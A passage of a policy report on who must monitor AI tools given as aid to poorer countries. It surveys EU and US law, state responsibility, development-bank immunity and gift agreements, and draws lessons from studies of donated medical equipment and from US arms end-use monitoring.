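An American model that its developer never offers in Europe would normally fall outside the EU AI Act. The rules for American companies that do offer their models there matter most for current gifts, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models in Europe. Their duty to report incidents to the AI Office is not expressly limited to harm inside the EU. But a company can report harm to a Rwandan patient only if it learns of it, which it will rarely do from its logs, and the duty does not require it to tell Rwanda's health ministry.

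Rwandan clinics might still benefit if a Belgian hospital found a fault and the French company fixed it in every copy. However, Belgian data would not show that the tool handled malaria badly.

Civil society groups have criticized this limit for years, mostly because of surveillance. European companies may still export systems that the Act bans in the EU, which AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, calls a "dangerous loophole." EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes the same objection. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* cites systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies that China used in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs.

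An export ban would be fairly simple to add, but monitoring abroad is harder because European officials have no authority to inspect a Rwandan clinic. A more modest change would require providers to send each serious-incident report to every government that uses the same system, so that Rwanda could decide for itself what to do.

American law requires even less. No general federal statute requires an AI company to monitor a clinic tool after release. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it covers events such as loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which in California's law means more than 50 deaths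 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as help with weapons. Missing one child's heart defect would not qualify, and giving slightly worse advice to thousands of patients probably would not either.

### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm but doesn't tell them how to monitor their products. It applies to products that reach the European market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume whichever is likely enough.

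The manufacturer can also be liable for a fault introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update that safety required. A company that never checks its product after release therefore takes a financial risk. The directive can cover a free product if the company supplies it as part of its business, so donating credits would not necessarily protect a supplier from liability. Open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product takes on liability for it.

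The directive gives Rwandan patients little direct help. They could usually sue a French company in France, but the court would not necessarily apply French law. Under the EU's choice-of-law rules for product liability, the court looks first to the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the company marketed the product there. For a tool supplied to Rwandan clinics, that would normally be Rwandan law, although lawyers could argue about whether a gift counts as marketing. A Belgian and a Rwandan injured in the same way by the same version could therefore have quite different claims.

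### Donor states

A state that gives AI as aid could in principle share responsibility for its misuse. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on when states are responsible for breaches of international law. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds states generally.

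The rule has little to do with drift or most harmful failures. A clinic tool that gives bad advice may injure a patient without the receiving state breaching international law, in which case the donor has not assisted a wrongful act. The rule fits misuse better. If an interior ministry used a donated clinic tool to find and persecute a minority, the receiving state would be breaching its human rights obligations, and the donor might have assisted that breach.

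Even then, the donor is responsible only if it knew. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, says commentators generally accept actual knowledge or near certainty as enough. When the commission was drafting the article, the Netherlands proposed covering states that "should have known", but the commission did not adopt the proposal. Carelessly failing to monitor a gift would be the typical case of "should have known", so negligence alone rarely meets the test.

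Lawyers disagree about whether the donor must also have intended to help with the wrong. The article mentions only knowledge, but the commission's commentary refers to intention. On the traditional view, the article does not cover omissions, so a failure to check would not count as assistance, and a claimant would have to point to something the donor supplied. Some scholars question this view.

The assistance must also contribute significantly to the wrong. Moynihan gives the example of a donor that supplies ten jeeps for traffic policing, which frees the police to use their other jeeps in attacks on a rebel group. She doubts that the link between the aid and the attacks is close enough. Similarly, if hospitals moved their records to a donated data centre and the intelligence service took over their old one, the donor would probably not be responsible for the surveillance that followed. The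 link would be much closer if the donor had supplied the surveillance software itself.

The requirement that the act be unlawful for both states also limits claims based on treaties. The United States has joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but not the one on economic and social rights, which covers the right to health. China has ratified only the treaty on economic and social rights, and the United Arab Emirates has joined neither. Customary law and other treaties bind all three, but a claim based on the right to health might succeed against a European donor and fail against the United States.

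The knowledge test can discourage monitoring, because a donor that never looks for abuse can say that it did not know. If a donor monitors its gift, discovers abuse and continues to supply credits or updates, it becomes easier to hold responsible. Many lawyers would treat a deliberate refusal to look at credible evidence as knowledge, but an ordinary failure to budget for inspections is not such a refusal.

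A claim would also face a procedural obstacle, because the International Court of Justice will not decide whether a donor helped another state break the law if it would first have to judge that state without its consent. Moynihan sensibly recommends that governments assess the risks before they help, attach conditions and follow up afterwards, but Article 16 does not make this a separate duty. US statutes provide for checks on how recipients use American arms, but no equivalent appears to cover a donated clinic tool.

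### Development banks and foundations

Development banks often promise to supervise the projects they finance. The best-known attempt to hold one responsible for poor supervision concerned a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, lent money for the plant on condition that the company running it met environmental standards. Residents, a local government body and a fishworkers' group sued the IFC in Washington. They alleged that the plant had damaged their environment, health and livelihoods, and that the IFC had paid out the money without ensuring that the company met those standards.

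In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that international organizations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued in American courts over some of their commercial activities. Lower courts had dismissed the case because their precedents gave these organizations almost complete immunity. Many lawyers expected the decision to expose development banks to claims over badly supervised projects.

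The residents still lost in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). A claim against a foreign government can go ahead only if its core, which American judges call the "gravamen", is commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the IFC had allegedly made its lending and supervision decisions in Washington. But it held that the core of the complaint was how the company had built and run the plant in India, so every claim failed, including the one for negligent supervision.

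The Supreme Court declined to hear a second appeal in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. The next month the residents asked the appeals court to reconsider. In a filing published by EarthRights (2022), the legal group that represented them, they argued that the 2021 ruling conflicts with *Rodriguez*, a newer decision of the same court. In *Rodriguez*, the court let Cuban doctors pursue part of a case against the Pan American Health Organization because that part concerned the organization's own handling of money in Washington. The 2021 ruling appears to stand.

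A Rwandan patient harmed by a bank-financed AI tool would probably face the same problem as the residents of Gujarat. Even if the patient showed that staff in Washington had promised to check the tool every year and never did, a court would likely find that the core of the complaint was what happened in the clinic. The appeals court stressed that it was deciding only the case before it. A patient might have a slightly better chance if the bank's own staff had operated the monitoring system from Washington and ignored an alarm, although the injury would still have happened abroad.

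Private foundations have no such immunity, but they have few monitoring duties. American tax law requires them to follow up certain grants, particularly those to organizations that are not public charities, and to obtain reports on how the recipients spent the money. Grants to foreign governments for charitable purposes are generally exempt. Even where the requirement applies, a foundation could receive accurate accounts without learning that the tool it funded was giving dangerous advice.

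### Receiving governments

The receiving government's duties are broader. Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda have joined the UN treaty that protects the right to health. The committee that oversees the treaty interprets this right as requiring governments to protect people from harm by private parties, and specifically mentions controlling how those parties market medical equipment. A government that lets a donated tool into its clinics and ignores repeated reports of injury would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

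The same treaty allows for poverty by requiring governments to realize these rights progressively, using the maximum of their available resources. A ministry could fairly argue that it cannot afford to survey 1,500 patients by telephone every month. It would have more trouble justifying the lack of a complaints number, or its failure to ask the donor to pay for the survey.

Data protection laws are more specific. Kenya's and Rwanda's give people rights concerning decisions made solely by automated processing, and Brazil's lets people ask for a review of such decisions. A welfare system that rejected applicants automatically could come under these rules. A tool such as AI Consult is largely outside them because a clinician makes the final decision, even if the clinician usually follows the tool's advice. Data protection law would still apply if somebody searched the clinic's records for an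 improper purpose.

Fewer recipients have laws written for AI. Vietnam's took effect on March 1, 2026 and includes duties to handle and report serious incidents. Health, education and finance systems already in use there have until September 2027 to comply. Kazakhstan's law took effect in January 2026. Peru passed an AI law in 2023 and added detailed regulations in 2025 that set extra requirements for high-risk uses, including in health and social programmes. Most African governments still rely on strategies and policies, such as Rwanda's AI policy, that guide officials but give patients little to enforce.

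Vietnam's law also covers foreign organizations that take part in AI activities in the country. A recipient country can therefore create the duty that European law leaves out, by requiring any supplier that wants its tool used in public clinics to report incidents to the health ministry. A small country that fears losing suppliers could adopt the rule jointly with others.

### What a gift agreement can add

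A contract can create these duties sooner than legislation can. The recipient could copy the EU's reporting deadlines into the agreement but require the supplier to notify the health ministry of any fault, regardless of where the supplier learned of it. The recipient could also ask for the information that the amended AI Act requires original providers to give later ones, such as how the system is known to fail, but leave out the clause that lets the original provider opt out.

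A bank can also agree to more. The American statute that gives international organizations immunity lets them waive it expressly in a contract. A financing agreement could therefore let the recipient, or even injured patients, sue if the bank failed to do the monitoring it had promised. Banks will resist this, and the appeals court in the Gujarat case held that the IFC had not waived its immunity. Independent arbitration over a short list of monitoring duties might be easier to negotiate.

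A gift makes some of this drafting harder. In countries that follow English contract law, including Kenya and Uganda, a court will not normally enforce a promise if the other side gives nothing in return. The parties can avoid this by signing a deed, a formal document that is binding even if only one side gives something, or by exchanging promises. For example, the supplier could promise to test each new version, and the ministry could promise to supply the test cases.

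The agreement should also settle what happens after a breach. A ministry that paid nothing for a tool may find it hard to prove a financial loss when the supplier skips a safety test, so the agreement should let the ministry hire someone else to do the test and charge the supplier. Patients usually cannot enforce a contract they did not sign unless the contract expressly gives them that right and the law governing it allows this.

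Whether a document is binding does not depend on its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were an international agreement, because they recorded commitments the governments had accepted. An agreement between a state and a company cannot be a treaty, but it can be an enforceable contract if the parties meant it to be one.

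Non-binding memorandums like Rwanda's with Anthropic are normal in technology partnerships, according to Sofi. They have some value because officials can sign them quickly and breaking a public promise can be embarrassing. But if Anthropic promised in such a document to warn the health ministry about faults and then failed to, the ministry could complain but could not ask a court to enforce the promise.

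The ministry may have binding duties of its own. Government developers who use donated credits normally have to accept the supplier's terms of service, which typically forbid certain uses, allow the supplier to suspend an account, and limit the supplier's liability. Unless the parties also sign a contract on monitoring, those terms may be the only part of the arrangement that either side can enforce.

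## Whether recipients can keep donated technology working: the record of medical devices

The law gives the receiving government the broadest duties, so a lot depends on whether recipients can look after the technology they accept. Hospitals in poorer countries have received donated machines for decades, often from donors who did little after delivery. Researchers have counted how many of these machines still work.

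*Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries*, a paper by Compton and colleagues for the US National Academy of Medicine, describes an X-ray machine received by a hospital in eastern Uganda. The machine seemed to be in good order but later failed during a procedure. The hospital had no technician, so the machine stood unused for months. A technician who eventually came from Kampala thought he knew which part had failed but could not confirm it without the manual. A replacement had to come from abroad and cost more than the hospital felt it could spare, so the machine stayed out of use.

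### Where the 40% figure comes from

Imperial College London's *Donated medical equipment inappropriate for developing countries, report shows* announces a report that the university helped to publish. It says that an estimated 40% of all healthcare equipment in poorer countries is out of service, based on hospital inventories. Many articles apply this figure to donated equipment only, as do Compton and colleagues. Time's article on the report, *Why 40% of Donated Medical Equipment Goes Unused in Poor Countries*, does the same in its headline, but its text applies the figure to health-care equipment in general.

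The figure appears to go back to a 2011 study by Perry and Malkin, who compiled inventories of about 112,000 pieces of equipment from 16 countries. They found that about 38% of the equipment in developing countries was out of service, but the inventories covered hospital equipment in general, not just donated equipment. The figure is easy to mistake for one about donations because the study's title refers to them and its discussion applies the average to donated machines.

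WHO's *Medical device donations* (2024), a guide for donors and recipients, reports that the share of equipment out of order in the study ranged from 0.83% in one country to 47% in another. WHO attributes the uneven evidence partly to the lack of a standard survey method. Some hospitals keep broken machines on the premises, while others dump them far away and keep no record, which can make those hospitals appear to have fewer failures.

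*How to improve regulatory practices for refurbished medical devices* (Shukla, Kalaiselvan and Raghuvanshi, 2023) repeats a more alarming claim, that only 10% to 30% of donated equipment ever goes into use. WHO's director-general gave the same figure at a meeting in 2010, but Perry and Malkin knew of no independent, peer-reviewed study that had followed a shipment of donated equipment from arrival to disposal.

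### What inspectors found in hospitals

Some studies do cover equipment that was mostly or entirely donated. *Medical equipment donations in Haiti* (Dzwonczyk and Riha, 2012) describes an inspection of almost all the clinical equipment in seven public hospitals around Port-au-Prince, five months after the January 2010 earthquake. The hospitals had bought only 2% of the 951 items new. Engineers found that 28% of the items were working and in use. Another 28% worked but stood idle, usually because they lacked a cable, a probe or a suitable room. The engineers judged 30% broken but repairable and 14% beyond repair. They found a total of ten user manuals and four service manuals in the seven hospitals.

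The 115 items that arrived after the earthquake were in much the same condition as the older equipment, with 30% working and in use. Scientific American's *Medical Equipment Donated to Developing Nations* wrongly reported that only 30% were working, when others worked but were not in use. The article also mentions incubators for premature babies that needed a higher voltage than Haiti's, but the engineers had found one laboratory incubator oven with this problem, which a transformer would have solved.

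WHO also summarizes a 2021 study of two hospitals in Benin by Trunfio and colleagues. Half of the donated equipment did not work, and another 22% was not in use for other reasons. Donors did not help with installation in 72% of cases, and 93% of the donations came without manuals. With 44% out of order in Haiti and 50% in Benin, the popular figure may be roughly right for donated equipment in some places. But data from nine hospitals in two countries are not enough to establish a general rate, especially since Haiti had just had an earthquake.

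The most recent large count comes from Ethiopia, where Woldeyohanins, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *The availability and functionality of medical equipment*, surveyed all eight comprehensive specialized hospitals in the Amhara region in 2023. Of 2,259 pieces of equipment, 25.3% did not work, with rates ranging from 13.4% to 42.7% across the hospitals. These figures combine bought and donated equipment. A lack of spare parts and accessories caused about half of the failures, and installation problems caused another 17%.

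Hospital staff told the researchers that national guidelines require donated equipment to come with two years' supply of parts and accessories and a one-year warranty, but that most of it arrives without them. One said that most donors treated Ethiopia as "a disposal site for medical equipment". One interviewee said there were more than 20 brands of microscope, so even a hospital with a repair budget could not find parts for all of them locally. A ministry that accepts AI tools from many donors could have a similar problem, because each tool would need its own test cases and staff who understood it.

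The Ethiopian study also suggests that relying on reports from the people who run the equipment is risky. According to records from health facilities in the region, 837 of 8,260 devices (10%) were out of order. When supervisors made random visits to hospitals in eight zones, they found 368 of 1,200 devices (31%) out of order. The two groups of facilities were not the same, so the difference does not prove that anyone hid failures. But a donor or ministry that had seen only the records could have thought failures were about a third as common as the supervisors found.

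### Gifts, purchases and loans

Unlike these counts, *Problems with systems of medical equipment provision* (Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin, 2018) compared donated equipment with purchased and loaned equipment. It covered 3,421 pieces of equipment in 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia. In the first year after arrival, donated equipment was more likely to be out of service than purchased and loaned equipment combined. After five or six years, purchased equipment was doing worse than donated equipment. Loaned equipment had the best record.

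Emmerling and colleagues presume that hospitals examine equipment more carefully before they buy or borrow it than before they accept it as a gift. This would fit the early results, and it supports the worry that donated equipment misses the usual checks. The later reversal is harder to explain, but hospitals may have thrown out the worst gifts by then, so only the sturdier ones were counted.

Loans may have a good record because the lender still owns the machine and may have a reason to keep it running. Free access to a hosted AI model is like a loan in this respect, while an open model on a ministry's own server is more like a gift. But lenders may also choose better machines or better hospitals, so the survey cannot show that ownership made the difference. Loans can also make recipients dependent on the supplier. Ethiopian hospital staff complained that only the manufacturer or its agent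 could service some of the laboratory machines placed with them, and that this was expensive.

### Hospitals with their own technician

If recipients fail to keep donated equipment working mainly because they lack skilled staff, hiring a technician should help. The closest test comes from Nepal, where the government set up a 48-week course for biomedical equipment technicians. *Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment* (Thapa, Yih and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 rural government hospitals that had such a technician with 11 neighbouring hospitals that did not. Two outside engineers checked 2,189 pieces of equipment between December 2018 and February 2019.

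In hospitals with a technician, 7% of the equipment did not work, compared with 14% in hospitals without one. About two-thirds of this gap came from faults that needed only a simple repair. The gap was smaller for X-ray equipment, with 13% out of order in hospitals with a technician and 15% in those without, and could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a resident technician helps most with everyday faults and less with complicated machines.

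Interviews help explain the result. Hospitals without a technician relied on contractors who came about twice a year. Staff at one such hospital had reported a broken X-ray machine and were told help would come in two or three days, but five months later nobody had arrived. At hospitals with a technician, a nurse or doctor could hand over a faulty blood pressure monitor and get it back quickly.

The researchers did not choose the hospitals at random, however, and the two groups differed in other ways. Seven of the 11 hospitals with a technician had at least some spare parts, compared with one of the 11 without. Nine of those with a technician also had a more junior equipment assistant, compared with three of those without. A hospital that manages to recruit a technician may also be better run. The government had no official technician posts for hospitals with only 15 beds, so most of those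 that hired one did so with help from outside organizations, which may have given other help.

Thapa and colleagues also acknowledge that staff may have spoken favourably of the technicians because they wanted to keep the programme. Most of the researchers worked at the Nick Simons Institute, which helped run it. These possible biases matter less for the equipment count, which outside engineers carried out. The study is fairly good evidence that technicians, parts and assistants together keep more machines working, but it cannot separate their effects or show what happened to patients.

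Malkin and his colleagues told Scientific American that out-of-service equipment in Rwanda fell by almost half after they began training hospital technicians. *Medical equipment in the global south* (Paustian, Gøl and colleagues, 2025) reports that student volunteers repaired 51 items in two Ugandan hospitals in 2024. The equipment had most often failed because of power supply problems, such as blown fuses and worn batteries. The volunteers gave up on another 36 items, mostly because they could not get the parts. Weak local capacity therefore reflects partly a lack of training, which a recipient can remedy fairly quickly, and partly a lack of supplies, which it may not control.

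### WHO's guidance for donors and recipients

WHO's guidance covers software as well as machines, because its definition of a medical device includes software that the manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A donated program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis would clearly count, and a triage tool probably would. A general chatbot would not, unless its maker intended it for medical use. National law can classify software differently, as the Kenyan regulator's decision on AI Consult shows.

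WHO counts a transfer as a donation only if the recipient makes no financial commitment and gives the donor nothing of material or "immaterial" value in return. A company that gives away credits and gets usage data or trained future customers might fall outside this definition. It would be odd for such a company to have lighter duties than a charity that gets nothing back, so a health ministry would do well to apply the guidance to both.

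The guidance divides the main duties as follows.

| Stage | Recipient | Donor | National regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | Lists what it needs; checks that it has the staff, money and parts; applies for permission to import | Confirms the need; tests the device; signs an agreement that sets out each side's role; supplies the documents | Approves or refuses the import |
| On arrival | Prepares the site; checks that the device is complete and works | Pays for the return of a device that fails the border inspection | Works with customs to inspect the shipment |
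| In use | Collects reports of harm and sends them to the donor; tells the donor how the gift has turned out | Acts on reports of harm; visits to evaluate the result | Gathers feedback on safety and performance |

WHO provides a form that lists 12 tasks, including training, spare parts, maintenance and disposal, with a blank beside each for the name of whoever has accepted it, but does not say who must maintain every device. The form also includes a question about whether the parties have planned to monitor specific patient outcomes. A ministry could easily adapt the form for an AI tool by adding lines for keeping logs, testing new versions and answering complaints. Any line left blank would show, before the donation went ahead, that nobody had agreed to do that task.

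The guidance is firmer about how long the donor's responsibility lasts. It says donors' responsibilities should cover the device's whole life, and that a donation project must last longer than the device. For a large scanner this could mean many years. The rule is harder to apply to an AI tool, which has no obvious lifespan. A clinic might use the same tool for ten years while the supplier replaced its underlying model every year or two. If the donor's duty ended with the first model, it would end just when the clinic needed someone to test the replacement.

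WHO tells recipients to agree with the donor on clear procedures for software updates, including new versions needed when the operating system changes. The updates should continue "for a sufficient length of time", which WHO does not define. Its acceptance form includes a question about whether the manufacturer or distributor will support a device for at least three years from purchase. A supplier that promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model offers much less than that. The update provision is mainly about keeping software running and improving it, and it includes no instruction to check whether an update has made a tool's medical advice worse.

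People who work on donations have disagreed about how much to ask of recipients. In 2013 Malkin, who was helping to rewrite WHO's principles, told Scientific American, "We've tried to shift a lot more responsibility to the recipient." He expected hospitals that requested equipment to make sure they could repair it and get parts. Paustian and colleagues disagree, arguing that responsibility for long-term impact "can never lie with the recipient". Their claim is more a moral principle than a finding from their fieldwork. A donor abroad can pay for parts and training, but it cannot make a nurse report a fault or a hospital manager release a technician to fix it.

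Companies differ in much the same way. Compton and colleagues report that the medical technology company BD treats recipients of its equipment as customers. Where applicable, BD pays for a two-year service agreement, usually with two years' supply of the materials the equipment needs. Medtronic, another device maker, requires organizations that request its products to guarantee maintenance themselves. Medtronic's rule may keep equipment away from hospitals that cannot maintain it, but it also excludes hospitals that could manage with help. BD's approach helps those hospitals for two years, after which they face the same problem.

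All of this guidance is voluntary. WHO's review of the research found "minimal evidence of widespread adherence" to published guidelines on donations. *A framework for the management of donated medical devices*, a study of public hospitals in Ghana, found that some visiting medical missions had left equipment behind without checking whether the hospital had the staff or money to run it. A laboratory technician pointed to a blood chemistry analyser that was better than the one in use, but nobody knew how to operate it.

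### Who watches a device after it is given away

When a hospital buys a device, the manufacturer normally has to carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting and acting on evidence about devices already in use. If a hospital reports that an infusion pump gives too much of a drug, the manufacturer can investigate, warn other hospitals and correct or recall the pump. A local agent often deals with the hospital on the manufacturer's behalf and provides repairs and parts.

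WHO says that many donors ignore the recipient country's procurement system and bypass the manufacturer's local representatives, or never find out whether there are any. Manufacturers also usually register a device's serial number in the name of the first buyer. If a Danish hospital gave an old pump to a Ugandan one without telling the manufacturer, a later safety warning would probably go to Denmark. WHO therefore suggests telling manufacturers who the new owner is. It also recommends obtaining devices for donation from a licensed business or other legal entity, so that someone can trace them if they cause harm.

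WHO makes the donor of a medical device responsible for post-market surveillance. The recipient then knows where to send reports, but a charity that ships second-hand pumps cannot investigate a design fault without the manufacturer. The arrangement works better when the manufacturer is the donor, as in many AI gifts. If OpenAI or Anthropic donated its own model, it would have reason to follow up reports of harm both as the model's maker and as its donor.

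Under the same WHO guidance, "the entire responsibility lies with the recipient" if no national body has the power to enforce the law on medical devices. This statement comes in a passage on import checks, so it does not necessarily cancel the donor's duty to act on later reports. It still leaves hospitals to judge a device's safety alone in the countries where they are least likely to get expert help.

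Surveillance also depends on recipients being willing to complain. Compton and colleagues write that recipients may hold back because they fear losing future donations or damaging their relationship with the donor. A clinic that depends on free AI credits could have the same fears, especially if it had to report problems to the company that supplied them. A contact outside the donor's organization would make honest reports easier.

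A warning about an AI tool could also fail to reach the people who use it. If a nonprofit owns the account and runs the tool in 200 clinics, the supplier's warning will reach the clinics only if the nonprofit passes it on. The developer of an open model, like the maker of the Danish hospital's pump, may not know whom to warn.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The record of medical devices is good evidence that technology can outlast the support that came with it, and that recipients without trained staff or supplies will struggle to keep it useful. Like the idle machines in Haiti, a clinic's AI tool could work properly and still do no good, because clinicians ignored it or the internet connection was too slow. Checking only that the software was working would miss both problems.

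Medical devices have to be repaired one at a time, but the supplier of a hosted AI model can correct it for every clinic at once. Software also doesn't wear out or need spare parts, and a lack of spare parts was a leading cause of failure in several of these studies. However, a local technician cannot repair the supplier's model. The Nepalese results mostly concern machines that somebody on site could fix, so they give only indirect support for placing an AI specialist in a clinic, where the specialist's main work would be to notice and report faults.

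The comparison between medical devices and AI is weakest when it comes to noticing faults. Staff know at once when an X-ray machine will not switch on, but a triage tool that wrongly sends a child home looks the same as one that is working. Even visible faults can go unreported. One of the Nepalese technicians complained that colleagues sometimes took a month or two to tell him a machine was broken.

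The surveys also recorded whether equipment worked, but not how accurate it was. An inspector might well record a blood pressure monitor as working even if it always reads slightly low, an error that could mislead a doctor for years. Such errors are the closest equivalent to an AI tool's advice becoming worse, and none of these studies reports how common they were. The failure rates therefore cannot be used to predict how often donated AI will give bad advice.

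Laboratories check for errors of this kind by regularly running control samples with known values through their analysers. WHO tells donors and recipients to ask about the cost and supply of such materials before they agree on a gift. A clinic could similarly take the test cases it keeps for checking new versions and run them every week, even when the supplier has announced no change. A donor could supply the first set of cases with the tool, just as it should supply the manual with an X-ray machine.

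## Whether a donor can detect misuse after handover: the record of arms transfers

Studies of donated medical devices show how equipment breaks down, but not how often recipients misuse it. There is better evidence on weapons. A donor government has almost no enforceable duty to monitor a clinic tool after donating it, but since 1996 American law has required the United States to monitor the arms it sells or gives away. The United States supplies arms to more than 100 foreign partners, and government auditors have described in detail how well the monitoring works.

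### What the law requires

The U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* requires the president to check how recipients use, keep and secure American arms. The checks must give "reasonable assurance" that recipients obey the conditions of the transfer and use the arms for their intended purposes, but only "to the extent practicable". The government could therefore excuse a missed inspection if it was too dangerous or the recipient blocked it. The president must also tell Congress every year what the monitoring cost and how many people worked on it. A similar report from an AI donor would show whether it was paying anyone to monitor its gifts.

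According to *End Use Monitoring*, the manual of the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), recipients of American arms must agree in advance to use them only as intended and not to pass them on without written American consent. Recipients must also guard the arms about as well as the United States would and let American officials observe how they are used.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) divides violations of transfer agreements into three kinds. A purpose violation is a forbidden use, a transfer violation puts the arms in unauthorized hands, and a security violation is a failure to protect them. For a donated clinic tool, the equivalents would be searching patients' notes for people without residence papers, giving the ministry's account to the intelligence service, and leaving the notes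 open to hackers.

If an arms agreement doesn't list permitted purposes, the law supplies a default set that includes legitimate self-defence and internal security. Many governments would describe a crackdown on protesters as internal security, so the default may not forbid the uses that worry outsiders most.

### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers arms that companies export under licence. Officials may check a deal before they grant the licence, before the goods leave or after they arrive. They mostly want to know whether the buyer is genuine and whether the goods reached the right place. Every licensed export is subject to the programme under the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring*, but officials checked only about 1% of licences and applications in fiscal year 2020, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report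 FY2020*.

In fiscal year 2025 the US State Department began Blue Lantern checks on more than 390 licences and applications in 82 countries. Of the roughly 350 cases it closed, 27% ended unfavourably, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department uses a watch list to help choose its targets, so the failure rate for all exports is probably lower. The most common problem, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. The department can respond by denying a licence or adding the company to the watch list, so the checks are most useful before the next delivery.

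The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors arms transferred between governments, including gifts, at two levels. Routine monitoring applies to all of these arms. At least once a quarter in each country, US embassy staff must observe one item or group of items, and they may use any available source of information. Enhanced monitoring applies to especially sensitive equipment, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices. Each year, officials must count every such item in the country by serial number and inspect the recipient's storage sites. One official told GAO that he always looks at the seals on missile containers and checks the missile for tampering if a seal is broken.

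The Pentagon sets the level of monitoring mainly based on what would happen if the item reached the wrong people. DSCA considers whether the United States could lose a technical advantage, whether encryption could be exposed, and whether terrorists could take a small, easily hidden weapon. A rifle that a lawful recipient uses against its own citizens meets none of these criteria, so it normally gets only routine monitoring. An AI donor that copied this approach would watch more closely for leaks of its model's secrets than for harm to the people the model affects.

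### What happens after an embassy finds a problem

By February 2025, DSCA was tracking 158 possible violations. State Department officials said they learned of such incidents mainly through monitoring by embassy staff. According to the tracker, 12 incidents came to light through news reports or social media, and recipients themselves reported 15, which involved problems such as lost equipment. DSCA's own visits uncovered four, and intelligence uncovered two.

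Embassy staff are best at detecting misuse they can see. In one country, markings on donated or purchased vehicles suggested that the army had passed them to an unauthorized unit. In another, a count revealed that night-vision devices were missing. But inspecting a helicopter in a hangar doesn't show whether it was last used for a rescue or an attack on a village. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon's monitoring was not designed to detect whether equipment was used for unauthorized purposes, although the law requires reasonable assurance that it is used for the intended ones. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate the programme, but the Pentagon had not done so by December 2025.

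The State Department is supposed to investigate the incidents. Since 2019 it has told Congress about three, one involving badly secured equipment and two involving vehicles held by a hostile armed group. None involved using equipment for an unauthorized purpose. The department has to report only substantial violations and unauthorized transfers, and some of the other incidents may have been as minor as a missing lock, so the number alone does not prove that it broke the law. However, the department could not show that it had assessed most of the incidents, and officials could not confirm that they had told Congress about five apparently unauthorized transfers.

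Some of the neglected cases were serious. In 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The tracker included the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a February 2020 report that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization, and that case was still open five years later.

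GAO traces much of this to unclear instructions. The Pentagon's manual requires embassy staff to report every possible violation immediately, but State Department officials said they did not want to hear about every one and disagreed about which mattered. The department's manual did not name an office to investigate violations or report them to Congress. Staff at one embassy heard nothing back about their reports and assumed that the incidents had not been violations.

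Embassy staff also have a conflict of interest, because they do the monitoring while managing the arms programmes and dealing with the recipient's officers. A Pentagon official told GAO that staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship. An aid official who had spent two years persuading a health ministry to accept an AI tool could be reluctant to report its misuse for the same reason. Giving the monitoring to someone who does not manage the gift would reduce the problem.

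The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which include defining reportable incidents, setting deadlines and recording findings. GAO still listed all six as open in April 2026.

### Surplus equipment

The closest parallel to donated AI is the US military's programme for disposing of surplus equipment. According to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025), the State Department approved 209 proposed transfers, worth $1.68 billion, in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Grants made up 94% of that value. Recipients generally pay for transport, repairs and later support, as hospitals often do with donated scanners.

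About 99% of the surplus equipment received only routine monitoring. The Pentagon sets the level of monitoring by the type of item, not by whether the recipient paid for it. Routine monitoring has no funding of its own, so embassy staff do it alongside their other duties. They are required to make only one observation per country each quarter, and it need not be of surplus equipment.

Officials in Greece said they may complete a routine check after seeing American equipment in a military parade. The parade shows that the army still has a particular vehicle and can drive it, but not how the army used it during the rest of the quarter.

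In one country, the Pentagon's database listed more than 480,000 items subject to routine monitoring. The embassy had one funded monitoring post, and enhanced monitoring took priority. Even with no other duties, the person in that post would need about 19 years to inspect all the routine items at 100 per working day.

GAO examined the record in Colombia, Greece, Israel, Morocco and the Philippines and found that embassy staff had generally done the quarterly checks. But staff can follow a programme's rules and still learn very little. An AI donor could likewise hold every quarterly call with a ministry without knowing how any clinic used the tool.

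The Pentagon also knows little about whether its surplus gifts help. Its database does not automatically identify surplus items, and the field for recording what became of an item was blank for every item in GAO's sample. DSCA officials said the best way to judge the programme is to ask recipients whether the equipment helped them build or sustain a capability, but the agency does not routinely ask. In one case, a country failed to provide the expected money and crews for three surplus ships. DSCA has agreed to record when surplus items are lost, used up or passed on, but says automatically labelling them as surplus would require expensive software changes.

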